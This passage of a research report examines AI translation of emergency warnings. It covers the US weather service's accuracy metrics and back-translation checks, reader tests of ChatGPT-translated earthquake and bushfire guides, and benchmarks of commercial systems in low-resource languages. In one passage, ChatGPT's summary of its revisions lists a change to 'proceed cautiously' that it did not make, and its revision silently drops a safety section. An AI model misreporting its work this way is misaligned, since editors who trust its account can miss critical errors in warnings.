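System A's only miss was *atraviese*, another correct Spanish verb for "cross". System B left out the "not", but once the forecaster added it, the software predicted the rest correctly. The scores are equal, but without a forecaster System A would probably have published a correct instruction, while System B might have published one telling people to cross the bridge.

Each correction also gives the software a correct starting point for its next prediction. In instant translation, the software continues from its own output, so one mistake can cause more errors later in the sentence. A score measured with an editor making corrections therefore probably overstates how accurate the same model is without one.

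The measure also counts an error as a success if the editor overlooks it. It would have counted *tronada*, the San Juan office's word for a thunderstorm, as a success if the model had predicted it, even though Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise the word.

### From 65% to 99%

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues estimate that LILT's general Spanish model would have scored 65% on San Juan's hurricane texts. The adapted model scored 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023. For comparison, the neural system that Wuebker and colleagues tested in 2016 correctly predicted 53% of next words in an English–German experiment. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but hurricane advisories are also unusually easy to predict because they are repetitive.

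A chart in Bozeman's slides appears to show how repetitive San Juan's 2022 translations were: 96% of the words came from the translation memory, the model got another 3% right, and forecasters corrected the remaining 1%. If so, the model generated only 4% of the words, and forecasters changed a quarter of those. If the WPA figures include sentences from the memory, which is unclear, the score for new sentences would be well below 99%.

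A percentage of words is also different from a percentage of warnings. The Lower Ashby warning has 25 words. If the model missed 1% of words at random, the share of such warnings with at least one miss would be:

*1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%*

At a WPA of 95%, the share would be 72%. Most of these misses would be harmless differences in wording, so neither figure is an estimate of critical errors. A model that scores 99% could make no critical errors, or it could make one in every ten warnings.

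*WPA vs BLEU* (Kim, 2024), an article on the website of the supplier, LILT, recommends WPA for work shared between software and a translator, and BLEU for finished text. LILT's customer reports list "AI Accuracy" separately from the number of errors that reviewers resolve per 1,000 words. The company advises customers to look at reviewers' quality scores when deciding whether a language is ready for instant translation. Those scores would be much more useful than WPA to a reader of flood warnings, but the weather service has not published them.

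### Scoring translations that nobody edits

The weather service therefore needed another way to judge its instant translations. It also wanted a "report card" that would score different types of warning separately, such as tornado and hurricane warnings, and a check that the scientific meaning was preserved in every language. It consulted computational linguists and developed its own method.

To make up for the lack of a human reference, the weather service uses back-translation, which turns the translated text into English again so that the original English can serve as the reference. According to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues, the process works like this:

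1. The system collects each English sentence and its translation from LILT, with the language, job number and processing time.
2. A separate model, which has no training on weather texts, translates the sentence back into English.
3. Five metrics compare the result with the original. They are BLEU, chrF++, TER, COMET and Fuzz, which scores the similarity of two strings of characters from 0 to 100.
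4. A dashboard displays the scores, so that staff can find weak sentences, products and languages.
5. Staff investigate the weak ones and retrain the model where necessary.

The weather service began with BLEU alone and found that it could penalise short but correct translations. It then added the other metrics, but names and numbers, which should stay the same in translation, often produced artificially low scores on chrF++, TER and Fuzz. This is a problem for warnings, which contain many road names and arrival times. The service now relies mainly on BLEU and COMET and keeps the others for extra analysis.

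The paper calls the dashboard a prototype. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, a 2026 conference poster by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, reports that every translation goes through the process automatically and that the results show which products and languages need retraining. Neither account describes the system holding back a warning with a low score, so the check can improve future warnings but apparently doesn't stop a poor translation from being issued. Improvements may also be slow under the reduced contract.

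### The "Tropical Weather Outlook" example

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues demonstrate the method on a single phrase, the title of the hurricane center's outlook for areas where storms may form.

| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | *Perspectiva sobre las Condiciones del Tiempo en el Trópico* | *Aperçu des conditions météorologiques tropicales* |
| Machine translation | Identical to the human translation | *Prévisions météorologiques tropicales* |
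| Back-translation | Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics | Tropical weather forecast |

The Spanish matches the human translation exactly. The French uses a word for "forecast" where the human translator chose one closer to "overview". This small difference is unlikely to hurt anyone, although an outlook gives the chance that a storm will form, and some readers may expect more certainty from a forecast. The next table shows the scores beside the weather service's thresholds for good and bad translations.

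| Metric | Spanish | French | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 6.6 | 0 | above 50 | below 15 |
| Fuzz | 42 | 69 | above 70 | below 50 |
| chrF++ | 29.6 | 38.7 | above 50 | below 30 |
| COMET | 0.72 | 0.94 | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| TER | 200 | 33.3 | below 30 | above 70 |

The Spanish translations score as bad on four of the five metrics and barely score as good on the fifth, COMET. The French translations score as bad only on BLEU, and they score better than the Spanish on the other four metrics.

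TER is the easiest to check by hand. Turning the seven-word Spanish back-translation into "Tropical Weather Outlook" requires keeping "Weather", replacing two words and deleting four. Six edits divided by the three words in the reference is 200%. The French back-translation needs only one edit, replacing "forecast" with "outlook", so its TER is 33.3%.

The BLEU scores come from the shortness of the phrase. The Spanish back-translation shares one word in seven with the original and no longer sequence. A common adjustment, called smoothing, replaces the zeros for two-, three- and four-word sequences with small fractions, and it reproduces the published score:

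*BLEU = (1/7 × 1/12 × 1/20 × 1/32)^(1/4) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 out of 100*

The French translation of "Tropical Weather Outlook" scores 0 because standard BLEU also counts matching four-word sequences. A three-word phrase contains none, so even a perfect three-word translation would have scored 0.

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues warn that they chose the phrase to show how the metrics respond, not to assess the model, and that BLEU gives artificially low scores to short texts. One title is too little evidence to conclude that the dashboard usually ranks translations in the wrong order. But length explains only part of the Spanish title's low score. The untrained model also turned a good Spanish title into English that differed from the original, which can happen with a text of any length.

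### How back-translation can mislead

Translating a good translation back into English can introduce errors, as when Facebook turned the hurricane center's Spanish into "cyclonic dizziness". If the dashboard's reverse model made the same mistake, the Spanish would get a poor score even though it was correct. Such a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but puts nobody in danger.

The opposite failure is more serious, because a bad translation can come back looking perfect. An untrained model could easily turn *reloj*, the mistaken translation of "watch" as a timepiece, back into "watch". The correct term, *vigilancia*, could return as "surveillance", which is one of the meanings Bozeman gives for it. Here is how that might look for an invented alert, "Flood watch until Friday":

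| Spanish | Possible back-translation | TER |
|---|---|---|
| *Reloj de inundación hasta el viernes* (wrong) | Flood watch until Friday | 0% |
| *Vigilancia de inundación hasta el viernes* (correct) | Flood surveillance until Friday | 25% |

The wrong translation gets a perfect score, while the correct one gets a lower score. The same could happen if a rain forecast used *duchas*, the word for bathroom showers. The weather service's termbase should now prevent these mistakes, but it cannot contain every word with two meanings.

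The weather service describes back-translation as a "worst-case scenario", meaning that the scores should understate the quality of the translation. This is true when translating the text back adds errors, but not when it hides errors in the first translation. The reverse models also come from LILT, and if they were trained on some of the same text as the forward models, they may be more likely to hide such an error than to reveal it.

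Some errors survive the return trip intact and still barely affect the score. Suppose the Lower Ashby warning contains three of the errors described earlier, and the reverse model translates each faulty sentence faithfully. Ignoring punctuation, the scores would be:

| Original | Back-translation | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to higher ground now, on foot. | Climb to higher ground now. | 67 (good) | 29% (good) |
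| Water will reach Mill Road by 9:15 pm. | Water will reach Mill Road by 9:50 pm. | 71 (good) | 13% (good) |
| Do not cross the bridge. | Cross the bridge. | 0 (bad) | 40% (neither) |

The translation that omits "on foot" and the one with the wrong arrival time both pass as good. BLEU flags the reversed instruction only because three words are too few for it to score. COMET, which can't be calculated by hand, might be stricter. However, Saadany and colleagues found that another neural metric gave high scores to translations with critical errors, so the weather service would need to test COMET on its own warnings before relying on it.

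### Help for staff who cannot read the language

A person who read those three back-translations would notice every error within seconds, which is the best argument for the method. An office with no Vietnamese speaker can't check a Vietnamese flood warning directly, but any forecaster can compare two English texts. This comparison is a reasonable way to find reversed instructions, missing sentences, and wrong places or times, as long as the errors still appear in the back-translation.

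Back-translation is much less useful for judging whether the translation suits its readers. *Tronada* would probably come back as "thunderstorm", which would not show that many Spanish speakers don't know the word. Awkward English is also hard to interpret, because a forecaster who sees "flood surveillance" can't tell which of the two models caused it. Because of these limits, someone who knows the language still has to be consulted.

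A strange back-translation is therefore a good reason to have a speaker of the target language check the text, but a clean one should not count as approval, particularly if the warning contains an unusual instruction. The weather service has not published how many real errors back-translation catches or how many good translations it wrongly flags, so it is hard to know how much a forecaster should rely on either result.

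### Ratings from the public

Readers can also rate the translations. According to the National Weather Service's *Experimental NWS Translation Website* (2025), the experimental site shows the English and the translation on the same page, so a bilingual reader can compare them and click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon. The site records each vote with the file name, message type, language and time.

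Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues describe the vote totals as a measure of how accurate the public thinks the translations are. They have postponed their analysis because they are still collecting votes. A vote does not show what was wrong, so a thumbs-down for a missing evacuation instruction looks the same as one for a clumsy phrase. Surveys in English and the five translated languages allow fuller comments.

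The people who most need a translation can't read the English beside it, so they are the least able to rate its accuracy. The votes also don't show how people would respond to a warning. Gaviria Pabon studies that question in *MAS ALLÁ DE LAS PALABRAS*, a dissertation on Spanish hurricane messages, using a survey experiment on AI-generated translations.

### What the weather service has published

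As of December 2026, there appear to be no public back-translation scores for any of the five languages, apart from the single-phrase example in Spanish and French. There is also no public count of critical errors, and no score for tornado or flash flood warnings. The only WPA figures are for Spanish hurricane texts and stop at 2023. The 2026 poster explains the metrics but gives no results, and the weather service promises "high translation accuracy" on its website without giving a number.

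In an older human evaluation, the San Juan forecasters consistently gave the AI models that Bozeman tried early on a C+ or B−, according to an NC State University profile. The grades are crude, but the forecasters knew both languages and the weather. The profile reports that accuracy rose sharply after the switch to LILT, but it gives no new grade from the forecasters.

A more informative test would be fairly simple. LILT's *Word Prediction Accuracy (WPA)*, a page of instructions for customers, recommends calculating BLEU on 1,000 to 3,000 typical sentences that the software has never seen, each with a high-quality human translation. At about five sentences per warning, that is 200 to 600 warnings in each language. The San Juan office could supply Spanish translations of hurricane warnings from its own work, but the weather service might have to pay translators to produce much of the set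 for flood warnings in Samoan or Vietnamese. Bilingual reviewers would also need to mark the critical errors, since BLEU would miss many of them.

Stiefel, who worked at the weather service, and Manning warned in 2024 that a mistranslation could lead someone to take the wrong action and be killed or injured. They reported that existing translation systems were not accurate or fast enough for high-impact alerts without further human review. The weather service now publishes such alerts without that review and has released no test results showing that its adapted models are accurate enough to make review unnecessary.

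## Tests of whether readers act correctly on translated instructions

The weather service scores its translations by comparing one text with another, which can't show how a reader would act. Few researchers have given people translated emergency instructions and asked what they would do. Most of the people they asked were students or fluent English speakers, rather than those who most need a translation.

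### An earthquake guide in Chinese and Spanish

The most detailed test, in which few Spanish students corrected the word for a doorway, used an 892-word guide to surviving an earthquake. Ayvazyan and colleagues downloaded the guide in October 2024 from a government website in Victoria, Australia, which offered no official translation. They had ChatGPT-4o translate it into Chinese and Spanish with one-line prompts, then cut the text to 442 words, keeping the passages that looked wrong or ambiguous. As a result, the students read a worse translation than ChatGPT normally produced, but the researchers could test every doubtful passage in about 40 minutes.

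The Chinese readers were master's students of translation in Melbourne, and the Spanish readers were third-year undergraduates in Tarragona. Both groups read the translation without the English and answered multiple-choice questions as if they were trying to survive an earthquake. The Chinese group has 62 students in the paper's text but 65 in a table. The Spanish group has 55, but the answers to most of the Spanish questions add up to only 47 or 48.

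| English instruction | Readers | Understood as intended | Main misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway | Chinese | 66% | Don't stand at the entrance (25%) |
| Do not use a doorway | Spanish | 44% | Don't go through a doorway (27%) |
| Hold on | Spanish | 79% | Hold on to yourself, or cover your head (12%) |
| Proceed cautiously | Spanish | 25% | Keep being cautious (73%) |
| Take cover | Chinese | 94% | Give covering fire, or cover for someone (6%) |
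| Keep a simple list of what to do | Chinese | 46% | Carry a work to-do list or a list of pending matters (54%) |

The instruction readers misunderstood most, "proceed cautiously", is among the least dangerous to misread, because a driver who misreads it stays parked. Misreading the doorway instruction matters more. The guide warns people not to shelter in a doorway because many indoor door frames are too light to protect anyone, but 19% of the Spanish students thought it meant "don't open a door". That isn't bad advice in itself, since the guide also tells people to stay where they are during the shaking. But a reader who grew up hearing that a doorway is the safest place in the house could still shelter there, because the misread sentence doesn't contradict that belief.

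The result for "drop to the ground" is harder to interpret. ChatGPT translated "drop" with a Chinese verb that can mean either getting down on hands and knees or lying face down. Lying face down is dangerous because a person in that position can't easily crawl under a table. The students could select more than one of four pictured postures. Ayvazyan and colleagues report that 48% of the Chinese selections (69 of 144) included the dangerous posture, compared with 5% (4 of 76) in Spanish.

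The 69 selections cannot each come from a different person, because the whole Chinese group had fewer than 69 people. The published question also asked which pictures did *not* match the translation, so selecting the dangerous one could have shown understanding, and the table lists the same 69 selections as correct. The verb is still a poor choice for an earthquake warning, but the 48% is not a reliable estimate of how many readers would have lain face down.

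The experiment also had no group that read the English. "Use a doorway" and "hold on" are vague in the original, so some misreadings may have come from the Victorian government's wording rather than from ChatGPT. The design of *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), an experiment with museum visitors, could help separate the two causes. Each participant saw correct and incorrect translations, and the researchers distinguished errors that affected the outcome from those that did not.

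Translation students probably read more carefully than most people would during an earthquake, and Chinese and Spanish are among the languages with the most text for training translation software. This suggests that the same instructions could cause more trouble for the general public, or in a language such as Dari or Samoan.

### Asking the model to revise its own translation

The researchers then tried to improve the text by having ChatGPT revise its translation using its own list of what makes a good warning in each language.

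The new versions had shorter sentences and more bullet points. In Chinese, the model put important points in bold and moved the action to the start of the sentence, as Chinese readers expect. It also corrected two of the tested errors, changing *puerta* ("door") to *marco de puerta* ("door frame") in the Spanish and "to-do list" to a checklist of safety steps in the Chinese.

Other problems remained, including the Chinese verb for "drop", which did not change. "Do not use a doorway" became "don't stand in the doorway", which is clearer but could still refer to the front entrance. ChatGPT's list of changes included a rewording of "proceed cautiously" in Spanish, but the sentence was the same, so an editor who checked only the list would have been misled.

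The Chinese revision in the paper's appendix also omits the entire English section for people who are outdoors, with its instructions to stay outside and move away from buildings, streetlights and wires. This omission is a critical error. The revision also drops a condition for drivers by changing "stop as quickly as safety permits" to "stop immediately". Ayvazyan and colleagues compared only the items they had tested, so their judgement that the revision was a marked improvement doesn't account for these omissions.

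Simplifying a text makes this kind of loss more likely. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026), a study of warnings simplified into plain English for foreigners in Italy, calls for more work on reducing omissions without making the text harder to read.

No new readers answered the safety questions using the revised earthquake text, so the evidence that it was easier to act on is mainly the researchers' own assessment. Detailed prompts don't always help. In *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?*, 132 Czech speakers rated translations from simple prompts above those from detailed ones. However, they judged the grammar and naturalness of marketing and literary texts, so their ratings provide little evidence about whether a warning is safe to follow.

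### What the editors missed

The students corrected the first translation by hand before they saw the model's revision. The researchers gave them the English and told them that ChatGPT had produced the text. The 13% of Spanish students who changed *puerta* had more help than a working editor would get, because they had just answered a question about the sentence containing that word.

An editor checking every word of the Spanish for "use a door" against the English "use a doorway" could still miss the problem, because the difference looks trivial until someone pictures a person sheltering under the frame. Asking what the reader would physically do is more likely to reveal it.

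The students then compared their corrections with ChatGPT's. Of the Spanish students who had left *puerta* alone, 46% said they should have thought of "door frame" themselves, but 30% considered ChatGPT's correct change unjustified. ChatGPT only half fixed the Chinese students' doorway sentence, yet 44% of them thought its version better than their own and 27% thought it just as good. Ayvazyan and colleagues suspect that the natural style hid the vague meaning.

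Before the experiment, the Chinese students expected ChatGPT to revise translations better than they could, and the Spanish students expected it to do worse. The two groups' opinions moved closer together during the experiment. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to culture, but one group was made up of postgraduates training as translators and the other of undergraduates, so education could also explain it. In discussion, most students in both groups accepted the use of AI for emergency texts if a person checked the result.

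### Bushfires, sharks and contaminated water

Professional translators can also leave a dangerous sentence unresolved. Hajek, Pym and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Machine Translations for Emergency Communications*, tested three warnings from Victoria's emergency website, about a bushfire, sharks and toxic algae. In December 2023, they used Google Translate to translate the warnings into Chinese, Greek, Spanish and Persian. They used Persian because Google did not offer Dari, a closely related variety that many Afghans in Victoria speak.

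The worst error came from a clumsy English phrase, "If you are caught in fire in your car", which in all four languages was translated to mean "If your car catches fire". The instructions that followed were to close the windows, turn off the air conditioning and get down as low as possible inside the car. This is sound advice when a bushfire is passing outside, but it could kill someone in a burning car. ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot made the same translation mistake.

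The researchers first tried their questions on two classes of translation students. Only 12 of 29 Spanish speakers correctly answered the question about the car, and they took about eight times as long over it as over any other. A further error in the Chinese translation turned "position the car towards the approaching fire" into "park your car close to a fire". Of 44 Chinese speakers, 9 gave the right answer, 25 were not sure, and 11 chose the option of parking next to a fire.

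Interviews with speakers of the four languages in Melbourne and Spain had similar results. Most people answered the other bushfire questions correctly, often using common sense, but all four Greek speakers were unsure about the car. Being unsure is safer than being wrong if the reader can ask someone, but a person surrounded by a bushfire may not have time. With three to six people per language, the interviews can be used to find a dangerous sentence, but not to estimate how often the public would misread it.

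Some errors affected only one language. The English instruction for people in a car was to cover themselves with a pure woollen blanket. In Greek, this became an instruction to cover the window with a clean woollen one. "Slow down" became "calm down". The Spanish instructions were to throw away a fish's internal organs before eating them, though readers would probably work out what was meant.

Certified translators then corrected the drafts. Hajek and colleagues asked for only necessary changes, but one Spanish translator was so thorough that they gave the job to two more people and averaged how long the three took. All three spent time on the car sentence but chose a literal wording that, like the English, could be read as referring to a burning car, so using a certified translator did not remove the ambiguity.

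Correcting the 481-word bushfire warning took 23 to 25 minutes in Greek, Spanish and Chinese, and 52 minutes in Dari. The translators worked at about 3.2 seconds per word in Spanish and 6.5 in Dari. At those speeds, the 25-word Lower Ashby warning would take:

*Spanish: 25 × 3.2 = 80 seconds*

*Dari: 25 × 6.5 ≈ 163 seconds*

Both versions could be ready before the water reached Mill Road if a translator was already at a desk and no sentence was hard to translate. The car sentence alone took each translator about two minutes.

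Stylistic errors also affected trust. The software switched between the formal and informal words for "you" in Spanish, Greek and Chinese. Two Spanish teachers said this distracted them from the information. A professional translator found the text "all wrong" but said it was perfectly understandable because people are used to machine translation. One of the Dari speakers suggested that people would stop reading after noticing a few mistakes. Correcting style may therefore be worth some time even where the meaning is clear, but in an urgent warning the instructions need checking first.

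### Rewriting the English before translating it

Hajek and colleagues also tried correcting the source text, a method known as pre-editing. They kept changing the English until the errors disappeared from Google Translate's Chinese and Spanish translations.

| Original English | What the translation meant | Rewritten English |
|---|---|---|
| If you are caught in fire in your car | If your car is on fire | If you are in your car and you cannot escape the fire |
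| It is too late to leave | It is too late for us to leave | It is too late for you to leave |
| Slow down | Calm yourself | Reduce speed |
| Go indoors | Go to the interior (possibly of the country) | Go inside a house or a shed |
| Football oval | Oval-shaped football | Football field |

Their main rule is to make everything explicit, particularly who has to act, what they must act on and where. They also advise against local expressions, two-part verbs such as "slow down", and words that can be either a noun or a verb. The original warnings already used short sentences and everyday words, so ordinary plain-language advice had not been enough.

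In the Lower Ashby warning, "Climb to higher ground now, on foot" could be reworded as "Walk uphill now. Do not drive." If the translation software dropped either sentence, the other would still discourage people from taking the car. Explicit wording is usually longer, though, and a phone alert has only 360 characters.

The participants compared the raw machine translation, a version corrected by a translator and a machine translation of the rewritten English. Of 18 Chinese votes, nine went to the rewritten version, seven to the corrected one and two to the raw one. The rewritten version also received most of the 12 Greek votes, but in Dari it won by only five votes to four. The researchers wrote in their summary that nobody preferred the raw translation, but it received two Chinese votes for the shark warning.

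The researchers had adjusted the English after checking the Chinese and Spanish translations, so Greek and Dari are the fairer test of whether the method works in other languages. It worked well in Greek, but the evidence that it worked in Dari is weak. One Dari speaker was still unsure about the car after reading all three versions, and participants who gave wrong answers about why the water was being tested did not correct them after reading any version. Hajek and colleagues concluded that, for these Dari readers, raw machine translation could not be considered better than no translation. One participant recommended spoken messages because some people in the community cannot read their first language.

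Reading order may also have affected the votes in every language. Participants always read the raw output first, so they already knew the subject when they read the other versions, which may be part of why they found those clearer. A stronger test would give each version to different people and ask all of them what they would do.

Rewriting the source text took longer than correcting a single translation, but an agency has to do it only once for all languages. The researchers estimate that it saves time once a text needs translating into about two languages or more. Agencies can do most of the work before an emergency, when they prepare their standard texts. *Testing the useability and applicability of Australian multilingual public service communications*, from RMIT University in Melbourne, compared four methods. In one, translators received a brief instead of a source text and wrote the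 message directly in their own language.

Many agencies would need help with the rewriting. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that emergency managers tend to use jargon the public may not understand and to leave out information. A chatbot could suggest a plainer version, but somebody who understands the hazard has to check it. Bittle describes a local official in Alabama who used a chatbot in October 2026 to make a graphic, which was meteorologically wrong, showing where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of high winds. A similar error in an English warning would pass into every translation made from it.

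### Correct words that sound less urgent

A reader can understand every word of a warning and still misjudge how serious it is. The US weather service accurately translates "watch" as *vigilancia* and "warning" as *aviso*. A "warning" means that the danger is imminent or already present.

Researchers surveyed English and Spanish speakers about the terms "watch" and "warning" and their official Spanish translations, *vigilancia* and *aviso*. NOAA reports that 66% of the English speakers correctly identified a tornado watch as an early notice of possible severe weather, compared with 38% of the Spanish speakers. When asked to rank five Spanish words by urgency, the Spanish speakers placed *emergencia*, *amenaza* ("threat") and *alerta* above both official terms. The researchers recommended keeping *vigilancia* for "watch" but replacing *aviso* with *alerta*.

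The gap between 66% and 38% may not come from the translation alone. The American system of watches and warnings is unfamiliar to people who grew up elsewhere, and a third of the English speakers also failed to identify the meaning of "watch". The urgency ranking is more direct evidence against *aviso*, because it doesn't depend on knowing the system.

Another Spanish term was a poor choice because it had two meanings. In the Council of Graduate Schools' *How Joseph Trujillo-Falcón Is Reshaping Weather Communication for Multilingual Communities*, Trujillo-Falcón says the weather service was issuing "hangover warnings" while people went to the beach during rip currents. The word was probably *resaca*, which can mean an undertow or a hangover. His team later helped the service's Storm Prediction Center develop a Spanish storm-risk scale. They tested several versions in a nationwide survey before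 choosing the wording. Major Spanish-language broadcasters now use the scale across the country.

Language models are poor substitutes for readers in judging how urgent a translation sounds, though they cost less. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, had people and models judge the urgency of crisis messages. People gave consistent answers whatever the language of the instructions, while the models' answers for the same scenario varied widely between languages, sometimes from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". A model checking the Lower Ashby warning could approve a weak translation because its judgement had changed with the language.

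### When people understand but stay at home

In the Natural Hazards Center's *La Voz de la Experiencia*, Gaviria Pabon describes interviewing 25 Spanish speakers in the Tampa Bay area of Florida a year after Hurricane Milton struck in October 2024. They said alerts in Spanish had helped them understand the situation, increased their trust and made them more confident about how to prepare. But many had still felt unprepared. Several came from places where the usual danger was earthquakes or heavy rain, and some did not understand evacuation zones.

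Others understood the warnings but stayed at home because they were unsure about shelters or worried about transport, costs or leaving their belongings. A better translation would not have provided transport, but it could have included the address of a shelter and the time of a free bus if the agency had put those details in the original. Some residents got this kind of practical help from neighbours and colleagues, particularly those from Puerto Rico and Cuba who had been through hurricanes before.

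The interviewees were recalling events from a year earlier, and 25 interviews can't establish how much difference Spanish alerts made. In the survey experiment for her dissertation, Gaviria Pabon asked Spanish speakers about the quality of AI-translated alerts and measured whether they understood and believed the alerts, felt the alerts applied to them, and thought they could protect themselves. These measures separate reasons for not acting that a simple comprehension question would combine. The dissertation's abstract gives no results.

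### Tests of newer models

The software in these experiments is old as of late 2026. By April 2025, ChatGPT translated "doorway" correctly into Spanish without any special prompt, although the problem with "drop" remained. In May 2024, Google Translate and four other systems no longer put the fire inside the car in their Spanish translations of the bushfire instruction. They translated the English word for word instead, producing something like "if you are in fire in your car", which is less misleading but still unclear.

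No published study appears to have asked readers what they would do after reading emergency instructions translated by a 2026 model. *Translating Under Pressure* used automatic metrics and human ratings of quality, and recommends that future studies ask readers to interpret a warning and say how they would respond. The National Weather Service is collecting public comments on its Spanish hurricane products until November 2027, but comments can't replace such a test.

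An Australian project may come closer to testing whether readers act correctly. Natural Hazards Research Australia (2025) called for research into whether weaknesses in AI translation change how people understand and respond to emergency warnings, and how far communities will accept mistakes. It suggested seven languages, including Arabic, Vietnamese and Punjabi. The University of Queensland's *The role of AI in multi-language emergency warnings* dates the work to 2026–2027.

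## Commercial systems tested on low-resource languages

Most people in the reader tests spoke Spanish or Chinese. For low-resource languages, such as Somali or Tigrinya, the best evidence on current commercial systems comes from automatic scores. In 2026, Bansal and colleagues at the University of Washington compared seven systems in 36 languages. A translation charity had marked 19 of these languages as priorities during the pandemic. Only two of the 19 had a usable system for translating out of English, the direction usually needed for American warnings.

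The researchers tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini), Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5. Flash-Lite and Haiku are the small, cheap models in their ranges. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the two GPT-5.4 models to save time and money. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-mini was slow and returned blank translations in low-resource languages. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models by December 2026, so these results indicate what a cheap language model could do in mid-2026, not what the best available models could do.

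### A test set made for a pandemic

The sentences came from TICO-19, a collection of Covid-19 texts that universities, technology companies and the charity Translators without Borders compiled in 2020. *TICO-19* (Anastasopoulos, Cattelan et al., 2020) sorts the languages into three groups. The nine "pivot" languages, such as Arabic, French and Swahili, are common languages across large regions. The eight "important" languages, such as Bengali and Tagalog, have millions of speakers in Asia. The "priority" languages, such as Somali and Pashto, were those in which the charity was receiving many requests or its partners were working. Most pivot languages are high-resource and most priority languages are low-resource.

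More than half of the roughly 2,100 test sentences come from Wikipedia, and about a third come from medical research articles. Only 99 come from announcements, and none come from weather warnings or evacuation orders.

When translating from English to Spanish, the seven systems scored 54 to 59 on BLEU for the research articles but only 41 to 44 for the announcements. Bansal and colleagues suspect that some suppliers had trained their software on the public articles, which would inflate those scores. The samples are small, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, the overall Spanish scores probably overstate how well the systems would translate warnings.

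### What counted as usable

Bansal and colleagues called a system usable for a language if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, borderline if it passed only one threshold, and unusable if it passed neither. The BLEU threshold is the rule of thumb from Google's guide. The chrF++ threshold comes from Meta's No Language Left Behind project, which set it as a minimum for a study of toxic content in translations. Neither figure comes from research on whether readers can follow an instruction, and they acknowledge that both are somewhat arbitrary.

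They therefore had four people compare English translations by Microsoft and Gemini with the English reference, without seeing the original-language text. The evaluators rated each sentence from 1 (critical error or incomprehensible) to 5 (complete and fluent), and a 3 counted as usable. All four rated the same 42 sentences for Hindi and Dinka, so the table gives the range of their results for those languages. For the other languages, they rated 168 different sentences between them.

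| Into English from | System | BLEU | chrF++ | Result under the rule | Critical errors | Usable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Microsoft | 53.3 | 73.9 | Usable | 0–2.4% | 95.2–100% |
| Hindi | Gemini | 53.7 | 74.1 | Usable | 0–2.4% | 97.6–100% |
| Lingala | Microsoft | 31.5 | 52.2 | Usable | 7.1% | 75.6% |
| Lingala | Gemini | 26.8 | 48.9 | Borderline | 7.1% | 81.0% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | Microsoft | 22.6 | 46.6 | Borderline | 11.3% | 65.5% |
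| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | Gemini | 27.4 | 52.6 | Borderline | 6.6% | 85.1% |
| Dinka | Gemini | 11.5 | 30.7 | Unusable | 38.1–59.5% | 19.1–33.3% |

The average ratings correlated closely with both metrics. An average rating of 3 corresponded to a chrF++ score of about 45, which matches the rule, but to a BLEU score of only about 23. The comparison has only seven data points, so it gives modest support for using the rule to separate good systems from bad ones.

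It is much weaker support for the rule as a safety test. Microsoft's Lingala translations passed both thresholds, yet about one sentence in 14 contained a critical error, the same share as in Gemini's borderline translations. The Lower Ashby warning has four sentences. If each had a 7.1% chance of a critical error, independent of the others, the chance of at least one in the warning would be:

*1 − 0.929⁴ ≈ 26%*

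Real warnings might be translated more accurately, because the TICO-19 sentences average more than 20 words and many are technical. The evaluators' lowest rating also covered gibberish, which a reader would be less likely to act on. But they manually checked only translation into English, which is generally easier for the software than translation out of English.

### Results in each direction

The next table classifies each language by its best system, using the scores that Bansal and colleagues published.

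| Group | Languages tested | Usable out of English | Borderline out of English | Unusable out of English | Usable into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Important | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Priority | 19 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every system was usable for high-resource languages, which is nearly true of the pivot group. For translation from English, 58 of the 63 language-system combinations passed both thresholds. The other five narrowly missed one of them: Microsoft and Claude in Arabic, Claude in Swahili, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini in Chinese.

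Khmer and Lingala were the only two priority languages with a usable system for translation from English, and both results call for caution. Khmer does not put spaces between words, so the researchers had to score it by character, which tends to inflate the result. In Lingala, only Microsoft passed, with a BLEU score of 44, while the next best system scored 16. Microsoft may have had better Lingala training text. That text may also have overlapped with TICO-19, which has been public since 2020. The researchers could not tell whether any supplier had trained on the test sentences.

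No system reached either threshold when translating from English into any of nine priority languages: Amharic, Dinka, Kanuri, Nigerian Fulfulde, Oromo, two forms of Kurdish and two of Tigrinya. Five of them had a usable system for translating into English. With the best system for each direction, an agency could probably understand a request for help in Amharic but could not count on sending back an understandable answer.

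BLEU scores are not fully comparable between languages, so the metric may account for some of this gap. Ticona and Anastasopoulos found a similar pattern when they tested four publicly downloadable models on the same collection. Three of the four had lower average scores when translating out of English than into it.

Commercial systems have improved greatly since the pandemic began. In 2020, Anastasopoulos and colleagues measured a BLEU score of 3 for a freely available system translating English into Luganda. Google's system scored 20 in 2026, but the result was still borderline because only its chrF++ score passed the threshold.

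Google had the highest scores for most languages, and Google and Microsoft generally did better than the language models in low-resource ones. But Microsoft was better than Google from English into Hausa, and GPT-5.4 was the best system for Kinyarwanda. An agency therefore needs to choose its software separately for each language. Bansal and colleagues report that some emergency managers have judged Google Translate as a whole by its performance in one language, because they had a colleague who spoke it, but performance in Spanish, for example, is a poor guide to performance in Somali.

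### Wrong languages, invented text and blocked sentences

When the researchers requested Kurmanji, a form of Kurdish that appears in Latin script in TICO-19, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced Sorani, which uses Arabic script. The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini correctly produced Kurmanji. An official who reads no Kurdish could catch the other models' mistake from the script, but would probably miss a switch between two languages that use the same script.

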